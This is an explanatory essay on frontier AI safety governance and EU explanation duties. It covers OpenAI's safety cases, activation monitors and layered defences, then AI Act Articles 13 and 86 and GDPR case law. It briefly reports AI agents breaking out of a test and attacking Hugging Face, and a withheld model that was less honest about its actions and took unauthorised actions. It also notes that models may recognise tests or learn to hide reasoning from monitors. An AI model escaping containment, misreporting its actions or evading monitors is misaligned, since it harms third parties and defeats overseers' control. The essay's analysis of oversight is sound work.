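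OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new kinds of complexity. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

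Most of the measures that The Indian Express describes do not require anyone to understand the model's internals. Developers should clean the training data, isolate the model from other computers, keep records that nobody can alter and monitor the model's actions continuously. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which training must stop. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 shows why such a threshold should consider the model's activations as well as what it writes. Another recommendation is to keep the chain of thought from the programs that grade a model during training, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning from monitors.

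eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that read its models' internal activations. An alarm from a classifier may be enough to pause a model, even if it doesn't show why the activations are suspicious. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe unless someone has measured how often the classifier misses real misbehaviour.

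OpenAI appears to have decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Zvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it was honest about what it had done and whether it took only actions that users had authorised. OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing which circuits were responsible, though that knowledge might help it fix the next one.

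Behavioural tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company first gave its own staff limited access to. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Learning from failures during use is reasonable when they are small and easy to reverse, but not when they could do serious damage the first time.

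By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use and then to public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. OpenAI had learned not to rely on isolation alone when its agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restricting a system can make up for a lack of understanding, much as a limit on the final dose can protect patients from a network that nobody can explain. But, as with repeated audits, adding layers greatly improves protection only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

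One of these layers, monitoring, depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal, which OpenAI now measures before release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have also proposed capability limits that developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the models.

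A rule like this would make permission depend on sufficient understanding, but its details are still vague. The company prefers to base the limits partly on perplexity, but according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that developers can't easily compare their perplexity figures. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

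### What European law requires people to explain

When an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, the law requires someone to explain the system or a decision to a particular person. That may take much less understanding than proving that the system has no hidden faults.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks scoring loan applicants, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Much of this information can come from testing. The developer of the pneumonia model would also have had to warn that its predictions for people with asthma applied only if they received intensive care.

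Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly describe the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

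The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13, and its original start date was August 2026. But it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it in practice until December 2027.

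The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. If the company believed this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her right to the information against the company's interest in keeping it secret.

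The court added that a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. This rules out explanations that are complete but unreadable. The court suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could do this for the loan applicant with a £10,000 debt by rerunning its model with different data.

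Changing a model's input and rerunning it is simple when the input is a short list of numbers, but harder when an employer uses a language model to rank job applications. To find out whether a gap in someone's work history mattered, the employer would have to rewrite the application without the gap, and the model might rank two reasonable rewrites differently. The employer could try many versions and report how often the result changed, but this would still not show how the model used the gap. The more a court insists on knowing the principles an organisation actually applied, the less it can accept a plausible explanation that nobody has checked for faithfulness.

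| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Sufficient to interpret outputs and recognise when not to rely on them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Sufficient to describe the system's role and the main elements of one decision |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The person affected | Sufficient to explain faithfully how the system used that person's data |

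None of these duties requires complete understanding, but a few true facts about a network's features would satisfy them only if they answered the recipient's question. An organisation could fulfil all three duties while using a model with a hidden objective. The AI Act addresses that danger separately by requiring developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and test them against attacks. A regulator who receives such an evaluation will face the same problem as Anthropic's auditors, because a clean result is weak evidence until someone knows how many faults the tests would have missed.
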